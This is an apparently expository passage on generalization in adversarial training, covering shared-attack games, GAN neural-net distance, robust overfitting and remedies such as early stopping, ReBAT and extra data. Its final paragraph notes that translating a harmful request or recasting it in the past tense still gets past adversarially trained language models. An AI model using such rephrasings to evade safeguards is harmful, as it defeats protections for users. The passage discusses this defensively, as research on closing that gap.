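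Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, found a similar pattern for convex losses when several computers train together and exchange results with their neighbours. Their upper bound on the gap increases with the strength of the attack and the number of steps, and their experiments with logistic regression were consistent with this. The growing bound is a reason to worry about long training runs, though it doesn't prove that the gap itself grows.

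### An attack shared by all examples

These guarantees rely on the attacker choosing a separate change for each example, which some attackers can't do. For example, a spammer might append the same paragraph to every message, or one program might generate all the messages. The best shared attack on a sample can exploit coincidences in that sample, so comparing φ_n with φ_P is no longer enough to establish the guarantees.

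Ozdaglar and colleagues show this with a small game. In the notation used here, the learner chooses θ between 0 and 1, the attacker chooses one number δ for all examples, and the loss on an example is

½θ² − θ + θ · (zδ − δ²/(2n²)).

Here z is mean-zero noise with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and δ can be as large as a constant times n. On the population, the noise averages out, so the attacker's best choice is δ = 0 and the learner's is θ = 1. On a sample, the noise values sum to Z, which is approximately standard normal. The attacker plays δ = nZ, which adds ½Z²θ to the loss, and the learner chooses a smaller θ in response.

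| Sum of the noise, Z | Learner's choice | Loss on the sample | Loss on the population | Excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 or −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The population loss is never higher than the sample loss, so by the usual test the learner generalizes perfectly. But its choice is still worse than the best one by about 0.14 on average, however large n is. This can't happen in ordinary learning, or in adversarial training with a separate attack on each example, because the lowest loss on a sample is on average no higher than the lowest loss on the population.

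They therefore propose measuring the primal gap, φ_P(θ) − min over θ′ of φ_P(θ′), and comparing its values on the population and the sample. When Z = 1, the primal gap is 0 on the sample and 0.125 on the population, so the problem is visible in the comparison. If the loss is concave in the attack, the population primal gap minus the sample primal gap exceeds the corresponding difference in worst-case losses by at most 4G\*C/√n on average. G\* is how fast the loss can change with the attack at the population's best θ, and C is how far from zero the best attack on a sample can lie. In the example, C grows with n, so this extra term doesn't shrink.

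The failure persists "however large n is" only because the formula for the loss contains n. More data would help in a fixed game with bounded actions. The loss is convex in θ and concave in δ, so the failure isn't specific to non-convexity. It also appears in the Nash gap, which at Z = 1 is 0 on the sample and 0.625 on the population.

The Nash gap has a different weakness that does matter for non-convex games. In a game without an equilibrium, such as the guessing game, it can't reach zero, even when the learner makes its best commitment, θ = ½. In such a game, equal Nash gaps on the sample and the population would show only that the players' incentive to deviate is the same on both. The primal gap is zero at θ = ½, as it should be when the learner moves first.

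A less thorough attacker can help the learner generalize when all examples share one attack. In the noise game, if both players start at 0 and take one simultaneous gradient step of size 1, the learner reaches θ = 1, the best choice for the population, because the attacker hasn't yet fitted the noise. This doesn't justify weak attacks in ordinary adversarial training, where each example has its own attack.

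Ozdaglar and colleagues extend their bounds to losses that aren't concave in the attack, but they assume an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal attack and whose output changes gradually with the weights. With neural networks, a small change in the weights often changes the optimal attack abruptly.

### What carries over in generative adversarial networks

GANs are a natural test case because the discriminator applies one rule to all images. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked what it means if the generator wins on a finite sample, so that the discriminator can do no better than guess.

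They measure how well the best discriminator with p parameters can tell real images from generated ones, and call this the neural net distance. With payoffs between −Δ and Δ, the distance on a sample is within κ of the distance on the population, with high probability, if the number of examples is at least of order

pΔ² · log(GG′p/κ) / κ².

G and G′ limit how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters and how fast the payoff changes with that output. The result holds because a discriminator with p parameters has a limited number of substantially different behaviours, and the sample is large enough to estimate the payoff approximately for all of them.

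The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance, both standard measures, don't carry over from the sample to the distribution in this way. In high dimensions, a moderate sample from a Gaussian is far from the Gaussian itself by both measures. A generator that matches the data distribution exactly can therefore look bad when compared with the training sample, while one that memorizes the training images can look perfect.

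The neural net distance has a limitation too, because a discriminator with p parameters can't distinguish the real distribution from a collection of about p/κ² images drawn from it, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The generator can therefore win by repeating those images, even if the discriminator gets more training examples.

Arora and colleagues prove separately that approximate equilibria exist. If small generators can produce any single image, a mixture of about p/κ² of them, up to similar factors, is in approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always outputs ½. A single network with about p²/κ² parameters can approximate the mixture, which gives an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies. The result holds for any target distribution, including that of a training sample.

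Together, the two results show that this equilibrium on the training sample holds approximately for the data distribution. The generator can't gain against a discriminator that always answers ½, on either the sample or the distribution. If the sample is large enough, the discriminator's possible gain is nearly the same on both, so the Nash gap stays small.

The counting argument also applies to learner–attacker games in which each player uses a rule with a limited number of parameters. But for a network with 11 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18, p/κ² is discouragingly large, at over a billion when κ = 0.1. The equilibrium mostly doesn't carry over to these games, because it requires a generator that can match the real data. In spam filtering, that would mean a spammer whose messages are indistinguishable from legitimate mail, so the filter could only guess which were spam.

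### Robust overfitting

In practice, the gap between sample and population is large. Yin and colleagues cite a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified about 96% of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. The learner could therefore lower its error on the attacked training images by at most 4 percentage points. If PGD found nearly the worst attacks, the network was close to an equilibrium of the sample game, even though it misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

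*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented robust overfitting on several image datasets. The table shows the percentage of attacked test images that the networks misclassified at their best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Limit per colour value | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
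| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Meanwhile the robust loss on the training images kept falling. An earlier version of the CIFAR-10 network did 8 points better than the final one against the PGD attack used in the test. By that measure, the final network's primal gap, or how much worse it was than the best commitment, was at least 8 points.

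Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, so in effect the learner does best by not solving the sample game completely. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and stopped when robustness on them was best. With a smaller network, this gave an error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. Larger networks had lower errors but still overfitted. Weight penalties and two common ways of altering the training images did no better on their own than early stopping.

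### Overfitting as an imbalance between the players

The overfitting usually starts just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate (the learner's step size). *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* explains this as the learner becoming stronger relative to the attacker. Smaller steps let the learner memorize the fragile patterns that the attacker adds to the training images, which it couldn't fit with larger steps, and it attaches them to the wrong classes.

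For example, suppose the attacker adds a pattern typical of dogs to a training image of a cat, so that the network classifies the image as a dog. The network then learns to call this image a cat, and so learns that the dog pattern indicates a cat. An attacker can then use the same pattern to make a new image of a dog look like a cat to the network.

Several experiments support this account. Robust overfitting followed whenever the researchers cut the learning rate and didn't appear without a cut. They also saved attacked training images that the network misclassified early on. Without a cut, later versions of the network still got more than three quarters of these images wrong, but after a cut they got most of them right. The mistakes also reversed direction, as predicted. If the network had often mistaken attacked cats for dogs in training, it later tended to mistake attacked dogs for cats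 in testing.

Overfitting was worst when the attacker could change each colour value by about 10/255, and milder for both weaker and stronger attacks. Weak attacks add few fragile patterns to memorize, and very strong ones add patterns that the learner can't fit even with small steps.

The proposed remedy, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate less sharply and keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its past weights. A second version also strengthens the attacker after the cut. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly under AutoAttack.

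| Dataset and network | PGD training, best | PGD training, final | ReBAT, best | ReBAT, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 type | 47.5 | 42.3 | 51.1 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.9 | 45.9 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 type | 24.8 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 27.3 |

"Balance" here means that robustness stays level during training. The paper doesn't show that either player is making a best reply, so this balance isn't an equilibrium in any sense defined earlier. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that small steps let the network memorize more and anything that limits memorizing helps. Rice and colleagues found that gentler learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, which suggests the sudden cut in the rate isn't needed to cause it. BETA also lost little robustness late in training, without changing the learner's loss.

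### More data and synthetic data

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still describes robust overfitting as a problem at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, though a milder one at 2/255. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls robust generalization a persistent challenge. Researchers now also report the robust generalization gap directly. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts robust accuracy on the test set from robust accuracy on the training set, using ten PGD steps for both. This measures how well the robust loss carries over to the test set, not the Nash gap.

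Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tested, only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. They added 500,000 unlabelled images, using labels from an ordinary classifier, and the best checkpoint's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. The error at the end of training averaged 47.1% but varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. They attribute the gap between the final error and the best checkpoint's mainly to this instability rather than to overfitting.

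Some theory supports this benefit. In a simple model where each class follows a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, one labelled example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy needs a number that grows roughly as √d. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that on the order of √d unlabelled examples can fill this gap. The paper's own training method uses altered copies of the training images instead of fresh examples, because comparisons in this field conventionally exclude additional data. These copies aren't independent draws from the distribution, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the method.

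Synthetic data can supply as many examples as the learner wants, but they come from the generator's distribution, not from P. Arora and colleagues showed that a generator can cover only a small part of the real distribution even when a neural network can't distinguish its output from real data.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Simple changes to a harmful request, such as translating it or putting it in the past tense, still work against adversarially trained models. The paper attributes this partly to training sets that represent the population of harmful requests poorly, and it replaces the fixed set with a generative model that samples varied prompts for a given harmful response. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not be enough. For example, if the training prompts are all in English and the attacks in training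 never translate them, the sample game still contains no translated requests.
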